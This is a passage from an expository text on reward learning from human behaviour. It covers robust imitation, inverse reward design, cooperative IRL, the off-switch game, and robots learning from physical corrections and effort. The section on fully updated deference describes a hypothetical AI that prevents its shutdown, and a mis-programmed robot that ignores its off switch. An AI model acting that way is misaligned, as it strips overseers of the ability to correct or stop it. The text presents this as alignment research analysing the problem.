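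Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, encountered this problem when planning for the worst case, and concluded that rewards need a reference point. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, offer the demonstrator as one. Their method, BROIL, maximises

w × (average of X) + (1 − w) × (CVaR of X),

where X is either the value of the learner's policy or its margin over the demonstrator's. The weight w sets the learner's attitude to risk, from 1 for an interest only in the average to 0 for an interest only in the worst cases. (Brown and colleagues call this weight λ, but it has nothing to do with the effort price.) If the person's own choice of the near box is the reference point, the far box scores 0.24w − 2(1 − w). The helper fetches it only if w is above about 0.89.

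In BROIL, the learner can directly choose the discounted visit counts that determine a policy's value, within the limits the environment sets. This makes the whole task a linear program, so the method is practical. A laptop solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. Optimising the threshold of the worst 10%, instead of the average below it, is NP-hard.

In one test, the learner had to maintain an ageing machine. Replacing parts had a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. The policy optimised for the mean reward never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the last of four ageing stages and sometimes in the two stages before it.

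In another test, a single demonstration stayed on the white cells of a grid, so it didn't show how bad the red cells were. The policy for the mean reward took a short cut through red. The most cautious policy avoided red when risk was measured relative to the demonstration. When risk was measured in absolute terms, that policy still crossed a red cell, because the white cells might also be bad and a detour would cross more of them.

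BROIL did better than maximum-entropy IRL and an older worst-case method in this test, but Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had used to optimise its policy. The comparison shows that the optimisation works, but not that a cautious policy does better under a real person's reward function.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a successor, describes the resulting behaviour as imitating the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and improving on the demonstrator where it is clear. This caution has a drawback when the demonstrator saves effort. The person took the near box partly to avoid a walk, and a helper that cautiously imitates them will take the near box too.

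### Treating a written reward as evidence

People can also express what they want by writing a reward function. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, proposes that robots treat written rewards, like orders and physical corrections, as evidence about the reward that the person really wants. Inverse reward design does this for written rewards. It assumes that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and wrote a reward that works well there:

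P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training).

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer tests it on dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about lava, and the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. If that prior is symmetric around zero, the mean reward for lava is zero, and a robot that maximises mean reward will cross lava whenever that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample reward functions from the posterior and plan for the worst case among them.

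The normalising term is again a problem because it depends on the true reward, and calculating it means solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer could have written. One approximation uses a random sample of these reward functions. Another treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them.

In simulated grid worlds, robots that used either approximation entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. This was also true when the robots had no lava detector and used 50 raw measurements of each cell. The task was much harder when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

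The planner in these tests used a worst-case reward function, chosen separately at each step, and its reference point was the average of the features seen in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose these settings because they worked best in a preliminary comparison, and they expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. They acknowledge that such a robot would avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

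With more evidence, the robot would depend less on caution. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines these rewards as independent evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to matter most, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea.

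### What a question is worth

A question can help the person more than caution does, because the helper can then fetch whichever box the person prefers. Suppose the helper that counts effort can ask for the exact value of d before it sets off. If the answer is −2, it fetches the near box, and otherwise it fetches the far one. On average, this is worth

0.50 × 0 + 0.44 × 2 + 0.06 × 6 = 1.24.

If the helper doesn't ask the question, it fetches the far box and gets 0.24 on average, so asking is worth 1.24 − 0.24 = 1.0 unit. All of this gain comes from the half of cases in which d is −2, where the answer keeps the helper from fetching the wrong box. Learning whether d is 2 or 6 would be worth nothing, because the helper fetches the far box either way.

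The helper that ignores effort gives d = 2 and d = 6 probabilities of only 0.12 and 0.002, so it values the same question at 0.12 × 2 + 0.002 × 6, or about 0.25. If asking reduces the reward by half a unit, the helper that counts effort asks, while the one that ignores it fetches the near box without asking. Ignoring effort therefore makes the helper's estimate worse and also lowers the value it places on checking that estimate.

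In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented in 2016), Krueger, Evans and colleagues study agents that choose an action at every step and decide whether to accept a fixed penalty c to see the reward. The agent receives the reward either way. In the simplest version, the agent spends n rounds choosing among options whose average rewards are unknown.

The best strategy is to pay for information for a while and then stop for good. If information is not worth paying for in one round, it will not be worth paying for in the next, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have fewer rounds left in which to use the information.

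An agent that must give up reward for each observation loses more in detecting small differences between options. If two options differ by a gap g, it takes about 1/g² observations to tell them apart. An agent that sees rewards for free loses g each time it tries the worse option, or about 1/g in total, while an agent that gives up c per observation loses about c/g². Never finding out which option is better loses up to g × n over n rounds. Each agent's loss is largest at the gap where finding out and not finding out lose the same amount. That loss grows in proportion to n^(1/2) for the agent that observes for free and n^(2/3) for the one that gives up reward. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000 compared with 10,000, ignoring constants.

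The agent also can't decide whether to observe a reward by valuing one observation at a time. A single observation rarely changes which option looks best, so its value seems close to zero, and the agent would stop observing too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations it would take to change which option looks best. The agent observes the reward if the total cost of those observations is less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now. This rule never quite beat the alternatives in their tests, but it was more robust to different costs.

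Some rewards are not worth observing, however small the penalty for observing them. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a reward for that position cannot affect how to play. In a long corridor that forks only at the end, the agent should observe only the rewards beyond the fork. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, a fork at the start, where every later reward affects the first choice and the agent should observe them all.

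Krueger and colleagues tested methods that estimate the value of information separately for each state. These did well in the corridor, but in a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they made too many observations and did worse overall than simpler methods. When each observation carried a large penalty, an agent that never made any did remarkably well in the chain.

### Teaching the helper

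A person who knows that a robot is watching can act to make their wishes clearer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the function and the robot a reason to learn it.

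Games in which the players have different information are usually very hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this one reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see part of the state. Only the reward function is hidden, so with S states of the world and K possible reward functions, the problem has S × K states. The robot can therefore base its actions on the current state and its posterior, without storing the history that led to them. The proof assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is not feasible in reality.

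They also prove that a person should not always act like an expert. In their example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so an expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

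More generally, making two staples and then 90 more is worth 92 × (1 − θ), making two paperclips and then 90 more is worth 92 × θ, and the mixed production is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The person with the two boxes can teach in the same way. Suppose the helper does not know whether the person minds walking. If the person takes the near box, the helper's mean for d is −0.34, so it fetches the near box. If the person takes the far box, the mean is 4.34, and the helper fetches the far box from then on. For a person with d = 2 and λ = 1, the long walk is worth 2 units less than the short one, but every later delivery is worth 2 units more. The person is therefore better off overall from the second delivery, even though the helper, which doesn't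 account for teaching, overestimates d.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching with a simulated person and robot, using 500 random reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach led to lower losses than expert demonstrations. The robot did best when it assumed that the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. If it assumed perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the person had no way to signal which one was true.

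*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) considers a robot that acts alongside a partner who shares its reward. The robot commits to a policy at the start of every episode and learns about the reward from what the partner then does. Researchers now often call such problems assistance games, and have since applied them on a larger scale.

### The off-switch game

The same reasoning gives a robot an incentive to let people stop it. In the off-switch game, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. Switching off is worth 0, and the plan is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

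Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan of value U. The robot's incentive to defer to the person is

Δ = average of (π(U) × U) − max(average of U, 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, because a correct veto can only prevent harm. In that case, Δ is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. If the robot is certain of U, deferring gains it nothing, and leaves it strictly worse off if the person might make a mistake.

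In the two-box case, the helper plans to fetch the far box and brings the near one if the person vetoes the plan. If the person never errs, Δ is 1.0, the same as the value of the question. The table shows how Δ changes if the person follows the Boltzmann rule.

| Person's β | Average value if the person decides | Gain over fetching the far box at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
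| 1 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| infinite | 1.24 | 1.00 |

Deferring is worthwhile if β is above about 0.08. At that value, the person would catch a mistake worth 2 units only 54% of the time. The threshold is this low because the helper is itself very unsure.

For a robot whose belief about U is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − (size of μ) × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

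The slope of π measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the plan. The first term is the benefit of an informed decision. The second term is what the robot would lose if the interruptions were random. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what to do and the child's decisions are nearly random.

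In simulations, making a robot less certain than its evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. The loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the uncertainty runs out

The robot in the game defers because it can learn something from the person's decision. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that this motive disappears once the robot can learn the same thing in another way. In the article's example, an AI considers three goals possible and begins to pursue the first. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it infers that one of the other two goals is the right one, but it doesn't know which.

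Suppose a compromise between these two goals would achieve 50% of what is possible under either. The programmers would achieve 70% on their own, and the AI could achieve 100% if it knew the right goal. Shutting down is then better than compromising, but the AI would do better still by preventing the shutdown, studying people until it knows the right goal, and then pursuing it. If some doubt remains that no evidence can resolve, the AI will average over it, as in the mean-reward theorem, and behave as if it had a single fixed goal. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

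Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the off switch being the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide.

Defenders of the approach reply that losing deference is harmless if the AI has learned what people want, since people's corrections would no longer improve anything. Arbital agrees that learning people's real values would solve the problem, but points out that as of 2017 nobody had a convincing proposal for a prior that would lead an AI to those values after it had seen all the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. No amount of evidence would lead this AI to the right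 goal, because that goal is not among those it considers.

A small programming error can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which case applies and advises the robot. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that makes the robot see the −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person advises. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the robot can earn in the other cases.

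An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on. The earlier theorems assume that the robot's posterior is correct, so they don't apply to this robot. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys the order. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average, but it works only if the robot cannot find a way around the switch.

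Carey also discusses a remedy that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, in which the robot obeys at first and checks whether its model predicts the orders it receives. This check can expose a bad model, but Carey argues that a robot protected against some kinds of error remains vulnerable to the rest.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors are harmless when a learner assumes the Boltzmann rule. The learner can still find an optimal policy if the demonstrator's most likely action in every state is the one with the highest Q-value. To rank all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about β. Ignoring effort can violate even the first, weaker condition, because a person with d = 2 and λ = 1 usually takes the box they like less.

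Suppose a helper that ignores effort watches this person make ten choices, nine of them for the near box. With β = 1, it then considers d = −2 about nine million times as probable as d = 2. If the person then asks for the far box, the helper treats the request as a probable slip, and the odds fall only to about 1.2 million to one. It would take nine such requests in a row for the helper to consider d = 2 more probable. After a hundred choices, 88 of them for the near box, it would take 77.

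A helper that allows for both values of λ does not become overconfident in this way, because it cannot learn from these choices whether the person prefers the near box or just minds walking. Asking the person is still worth 1 unit to this helper after it has seen a hundred choices.

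## The effort of correcting a robot by hand

People sometimes correct a robot without being asked. If a robot arm carries a mug of coffee too high above the table, a person sitting beside it can push the arm down. Most robot arms that work next to people treat such a push as a disturbance. They give way like a spring and return to their planned path once the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing.

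In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan proposed that the arm treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. Pushing takes effort, so people who push presumably think the robot's plan is bad enough to justify that effort.

### A model of the push

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, set out the model in full. At each moment, the person's reward is

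θ · φ(x) − λ‖u‖².

Here φ(x) is a list of features of the robot's state x, such as the mug's tilt or its distance from the table, each scaled between 0 and 1, and θ lists their weights. The push u is the set of torques the person exerts on the arm's joints. λ is the weight on effort, which is measured as squared force, so pushing twice as hard takes four times the effort.

The robot knows the features but not their weights θ. It treats θ as a hidden part of the world's state and the pushes as observations of it. The likelihood is the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1, so the probability of a push is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the Q-value of the robot's own action and the push combined, assuming that the robot behaves optimally afterwards. In its most general form, this problem is a cooperative IRL game.

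An exact solution would take far too long for a robot that must respond while the person is still holding its arm. Losey and colleagues therefore let the robot plan as if it were about to learn θ at the next moment, whatever it does. Such a robot never acts in order to learn, so it would assign no value to asking a question. It also plans as if it were alone, so it never relies on the person to move it. It keeps only the most probable θ instead of a full posterior, and it compares whole paths instead of single actions.

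### From a push to a new reward

A push lasts only a moment, but the person probably wants more than a small dent in the robot's path. The robot spreads the push over the neighbouring parts of the path, as if the path were an elastic band with both ends fixed. If ξr is the planned path, the bent path is

ξh = ξr + μA⁻¹U.

The vector U contains the push at the current moment and zeros at all others. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, and μ sets the size of the bend. The robot assumes that the person wants the bent path, with a likelihood proportional to

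exp(θ · Φ(ξh) − λ‖ξh − ξr‖²),

where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along a path. The effort cost now depends on the distance between the two paths.

The normalising term is an integral over all the paths that the person could have asked for. Losey and colleagues approximate it by expanding around the robot's own path, which gives exp(θ · Φ(ξr)). With a Gaussian prior of variance α around the current estimate, the most probable weights are then

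new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(ξh) − Φ(ξr)).

Each weight changes in proportion to the change in its feature. Suppose α is 1, and a push raises the total for closeness to the table by 0.3 but accidentally raises the total for tilt by 0.1. The two weights then rise by 0.3 and 0.1. The robot replans the whole path with the new weights, so it stays low for the rest of the task and would also stay close to a second table further along.

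The person now has to correct the accidental tilt too, so Losey and colleagues also tested a rule that updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most. In the example, the weight for closeness rises by 0.3 and the weight for tilt stays the same.

These shortcuts had a small effect in a simulated task with two possible values of θ. When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann rule, the robot using the shortcuts had a normalised regret (the reward it lost compared with the ideal path) of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a robot that kept the full posterior.

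### Two user studies

In the first study, ten people worked with a robot arm with seven joints that carried a cup. The arm made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Losey and colleagues chose the correct behaviour themselves and showed it to the participants, who then corrected the arm with as little pushing as possible. Each person did every task twice with a learning arm and twice with an ordinary one.

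People applied less total force to the learning arm than to the ordinary arm, and pushed it for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the correct one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the ordinary arm 1.7. They did not find the learning arm more predictable.

The ordinary arm was a weak baseline because it couldn't improve no matter what people did. Losey and colleagues made a fairer comparison in simulation, with a robot that kept each bent path but did not change its weights. The learning robot needed fewer corrections than that robot.

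The second study, with 12 people, compared the two update rules. In one task, the arm carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

| Measure | Height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | no significant difference | one feature at a time better |
| Error in final cup angle | one at a time better | one at a time better |
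| Error in final height | all at once better | one at a time better |
| Force and time spent pushing | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Updating one weight at a time also led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo, but it did not measurably reduce their effort. However, in a simulation where the person tended to pull the cup towards themselves by accident, it reduced the average number of moments at which they had to push from 5.24 to 3.56.

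Both studies used only two or three features, all easy to understand and given to the robot in advance. All but one participant had a technical background.

### The missing effort term

The weight λ that the model puts on effort drops out of the update. Losey and colleagues explain that this is because the penalty for effort does not depend on θ. That is true of the push the person made, but the normalising term covers every push the person could have made, and which of those would have been worth the effort depends on both θ and λ.

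The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows what the approximation loses. Let x be the change that a push makes to the path, and suppose that the reward from the features changes linearly, by w · x. The vector w is the pull of the features, the reward that the person gains per unit of change in each direction. The likelihood is

P(x | w) = exp(w · x − λ‖x‖²) / Z(w).

The normalising term Z(w) is a Gaussian integral, and it is proportional to exp(‖w‖² / 4λ). The logarithm of the likelihood is therefore, up to a constant,

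w · x − λ‖x‖² − ‖w‖² / 4λ = −λ‖x − w/(2λ)‖².

This is highest when

w = 2λx.

The person pushes the robot until pushing further would take more effort than it is worth to them. A larger correction takes more effort, so it shows a stronger preference, just as choosing the far box did.

Expanding around the robot's own path leaves out the term ‖w‖² / 4λ. Without it, the likelihood keeps rising as w grows in the direction of x, so only the prior keeps the inferred strength of the person's wish from being infinite. If the estimate of w starts at zero, the update moves it to αx, which depends on α, a setting the designer chose, and not on the person's effort.

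Suppose two people each move the arm down by one unit. One is strong, with λ = 0.5, and the other is frail, with λ = 2. The exact formula gives a most likely pull of 1 for the strong person and 4 for the frail one, while the update with α = 1 gives 1 for both. Setting α to 2λ would correct this for one person, but a single setting cannot suit both, or someone who tires during the task.

The loss matters less if the person keeps watching. If the robot changes its path too little, the frail person can push again, and the robot will update again. The missing term then makes extra pushes necessary, and these are hardest on the frailest people. If the person walks away after one push, the robot's estimate of what they wanted stays too weak.

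### Wasted effort as a warning sign

Another weakness of the update is that the robot learns from almost every push, even if it has no feature for what the person wants. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot's only feature is the arm's distance from the table. If the push also lowers the arm, the robot learns to keep it low.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed using effort to catch such mistakes. Someone who only wanted the arm lower would push it straight down. If a hard sideways push lowers the arm a little, most of the effort did not go into lowering it, so the person probably wanted something else.

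In a longer paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu and colleagues express this as an estimate of β. They assume that the person first decides how the features should change and then chooses a push that achieves this. All the pushes that lead to the same features earn the same reward from them, so this reward cancels and only effort remains:

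P(u | features, β) is proportional to exp(−βλ‖u‖²).

Let u* be the smallest push that would have changed the features in the same way, and let k be the number of dimensions of a push. Approximating the normalising term around u* gives a log-likelihood of

(k/2) × log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²),

up to a constant. Its slope with respect to β is k/(2β) − λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²). Setting this to zero gives the estimate

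β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

For example, let k = 2, λ = 0.1 and ‖u‖ = 3. If the smallest sufficient push has size 2.9, then β̂ = 2 / (0.2 × 0.59), or about 17. If a push of size 1 would have been enough, then β̂ = 2 / (0.2 × 8) = 1.25. When the features respond linearly, u* is the part of the push that points in the useful direction, and the difference between the squared sizes of u and u* is the squared size of the sideways part. The push is then about 15 degrees off target in the first case and about 71 degrees in the second.

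A high β̂ means that the robot's features explain the push well. To interpret intermediate values, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes for which they knew what the person was trying to correct. They fitted one distribution of β̂ to the pushes that the robot's features could explain and another to the rest. For each new push, the robot uses these distributions to calculate the probability that its features explain the push. The lower the probability, the more the robot scales down its usual update, and if the probability is close to zero, it ignores the push.

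The value of λ makes no difference after this calibration, because changing it rescales every β̂ by the same factor. The 2018 version of the formula leaves out λ. Effort therefore helps the robot decide whether to learn from a push, but does not show how strong the person's wish is.

The formula can even give a lower β̂ when a person pushes harder. Suppose someone pushes twice as hard in the same direction as in the first example, so that ‖u‖ is 6 and ‖u*‖ is 5.8. The aim is just as good, but β̂ falls from 17 to about 4 because the wasted effort has quadrupled. By the derivation above, the harder push should be evidence of a stronger wish, but a robot using this formula may learn less from it.

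### Testing the warning sign

Bobu and colleagues first tested the general idea on demonstrations, where a person guides the arm along a whole path. Here the robot can feasibly keep a joint posterior over θ and β. It considered 19 sets of weights for three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop) and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Because scaling the reward has the same effect as scaling β, each set of weights had length 1.

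Twelve people gave demonstrations with several different goals:

- **Avoiding the laptop.** The robot found the right weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. The other two passed too close to the laptop. From all 12 together, it still found the right weights, but with β at about 1 instead of 100.
- **Keeping the cup away from the person's body.** The robot had no feature for this. It spread its probability over all the weights and the lowest values of β, as it should.
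- **The same goal from a different starting point.** Some people's paths now happened to avoid the laptop as well, and the robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what mattered.
- **Keeping the cup close to the table.** The mathematically best path drops to the table at once and stays just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration was ambiguous, though all 12 together pointed to the right weights.

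To test corrections, another 12 people each pushed a robot arm that was not learning. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). When the robot lacked that feature, the push still changed its known features enough to mislead a robot that learned from every push.

A final study, which both papers report, had 12 participants and four tasks. The arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either had or lacked a feature for the mistake. Estimating β led to significantly lower regret than a fixed β when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), and the two methods performed equally well when it had the feature. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the estimated β, but did not feel that the robot understood the task better. We would expect this, since the method keeps the robot from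 learning the wrong thing but does not teach it the missing feature.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. The model of effort could be wrong, for example, because the formula treats a given amount of force as equally tiring in every direction. A person with a stiff shoulder may find it easier to push the robot's arm diagonally than straight down. The robot would treat the diagonal push as wasted effort and ignore a correction it could have interpreted.

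They also warn that a robot with many features can nearly always find some explanation for a single push, and would need many varied examples to notice that something is missing. The calibration needs recordings of people with known goals, and Bobu and colleagues had no way to automate it.

### Corrections that belong together

Sometimes a push can only be interpreted correctly together with the next one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), by Li, Canberk and colleagues, describes two robot arms that carry a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves that arm in the right direction but squeezes or stretches the bag, and a second push on the other arm restores the bag's shape. A robot that treats the pushes as independent will infer from the first that the person does not mind damaging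 the bag.

Li and colleagues give the whole sequence of K corrections a score:

D = (sum of the rewards of the successive bent paths) − γ × (sum of the squared pushes).

Earlier paths count less, and γ is the weight on effort. The likelihood of the sequence is exp(D) divided by exp(D*), where D* is the best score that K corrections could have reached under the same θ. A reward function therefore becomes less likely if the person could have done better under it with less effort.

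In this version, effort does affect what the robot learns. Losey and colleagues approximate the normalising term at the robot's own path, whereas Li and colleagues approximate it at the best possible corrections for each θ. For a single correction with linear rewards, their method gives the exact result, w = 2λx. It takes more computation, because finding D* requires choosing both the timing and the force of every correction, so Li and colleagues calculate D* in advance for a small number of candidate reward functions.

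Nine people each corrected a real pair of robot arms five times, and the robot inferred which of three reward functions they had in mind. It was right 82% of the time when it used the sequence of corrections, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each correction as independent. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. In an online simulation with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the sequence when there was one robot to correct, but much less informative when there were two.

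These results show the value of considering corrections together. All three methods included an effort term, so the comparison does not measure how much that term contributes.

### What it means when nobody pushes

Under the update of Losey and colleagues, the robot learns nothing while the person leaves it alone, because the features do not change. With the missing term, it would learn from these moments too. If the person does not push, x is zero and the log-likelihood is −‖w‖² / 4λ, so each moment without a push is some evidence that the person is content. The easier it is to push, the stronger this evidence is.

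Even the exact model probably infers too much when a person doesn't push. A very light push has almost no cost under λ‖u‖², so the model predicts a slight push for every slight dissatisfaction. Real people also have to watch the robot, reach over and take hold of the arm. If this has a fixed cost c, they will push only if the best push is worth more than c, that is, if ‖w‖² / (4λ) > c. With c = 0.5, the strong person with λ = 0.5 pushes when the pull ‖w‖ is above 1, but the frail person with λ = 2 pushes only when it is above 2.

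Some models already include a threshold of this kind. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, describe one, MILE, in which people become likely to intervene once the value of what they want exceeds the value they expect from the robot by more than a set amount. Wang and Fitzgerald also propose a way to learn from the moments before a correction. One version assumes that, in the person's view, the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until they step in, and another assumes that it first improves and then gets worse.

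Wang and Fitzgerald tested these ideas on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the corrected path with the planned one was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while the moments before the correction were useful for predicting when people would step in. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, including for people outside the training data. But these comparisons leave out the effort of stepping in, so they cannot distinguish a patient person from one who finds it hard to reach the robot.

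### Asking for the right demonstration

Teaching a robot takes attention as well as force. A person concentrating on keeping a cup upright may guide the robot past a laptop at a different distance each time, even if they care about the laptop. The robot cannot infer from the demonstrations alone whether the person is indifferent to the distance or could not attend to both the cup and the laptop at once.

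Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent attention by giving each feature its own β:

P(path) is proportional to exp(sum over all features i of βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(path)).

If βᵢ is zero, feature i's weight θᵢ has no effect on the path, so the demonstrations provide no information about it. To find such features, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator did or did not pay attention to it. Before this, a language model removes features irrelevant to the task, because these also vary. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assigns a high β to the named feature and a low β to the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

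Twelve people tested the requests on a real robot arm. They knew all four goals of the task from the start. The table shows how their new demonstrations changed the robot's normalised reward.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Most of the gain came from using separate values of β. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the other demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues used separate values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But these values are justified only if the robot knows what people were attending to. After an explanation, participants overwhelmingly reported that they had emphasised the named feature, whereas those who had watched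 the robot's behaviour often picked the wrong one. The study did not test whether the robot could find the right feature from people's demonstrations, because the explanation was always correct.

The explanations did not significantly reduce the workload of teaching, which participants rated at 25.6 with an explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot. They still had to guide the same arm through the same movement. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot first and two preferred no guidance. One of those who preferred watching found it easiest to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", much as the models of effort would predict.

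People can also correct a robot by changing the scene instead of its movement. When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, they also lengthen its path, change its posture and move it away from other objects, and the robot cannot tell which of these changes they wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a method that replays the robot's movement unchanged while the person moves or alters virtual objects until the movement is acceptable. Because only the objects change, the robot can attribute the correction to them.

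In one test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When trained on movements of the arm, none of the four models that Ngui and colleagues tried could learn that only the laptop mattered. One of them did learn a feature close to the correct one from edits to the scene. Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves, so it is not yet clear whether other people would find it natural to teach a robot this way.

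They also suggest asking people to move the robot or an object just far enough to make the behaviour acceptable. This could show how much a preference matters compared with the effort of moving, which the robot cannot infer from an ordinary push unless it already has the value of λ.

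## When reward and effort cannot be told apart

A learner can predict people's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose a rower trains on 99 cold mornings and races on the hundredth. A learner that infers she enjoys cold mornings predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that infers she is training for the race could predict all 100, but if it wrongly predicts that she will rest on two of the mornings, it gets only 98 right. Comparing the two by accuracy would therefore favour the learner that is wrong about her goal.

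The first learner's mistake leads to wrong predictions once circumstances change. If the rower gets a machine that lets her train just as well in a warm room, the first learner will still predict that she trains on the river.

Even a learner that predicts behaviour correctly in all circumstances can infer the wrong reward. Suppose a man watches videos in bed until two in the morning, at home or in a hotel, however often he resolves to stop. A learner that treats this as a preference would predict his behaviour perfectly, but an assistant that queued up more videos on that basis would not be helping him.

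### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this worry as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and laziness. The learner's task is to split the person's policy into a planner and a reward function. It already knows the whole policy, so more observation would not help.

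Every reward function can be part of such a split, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three splits that work for anyone:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
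- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Under the third split, the office worker hates every step towards the kitchen and takes it for that reason.

The learners in earlier sections avoided this problem by fixing the planner in advance, usually as the Boltzmann rule. Without some assumption about planners, a Bayesian learner cannot calculate the likelihood of the behaviour under a given reward function. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because a planner can specify what the person does in each one.

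### Why simplicity is not enough

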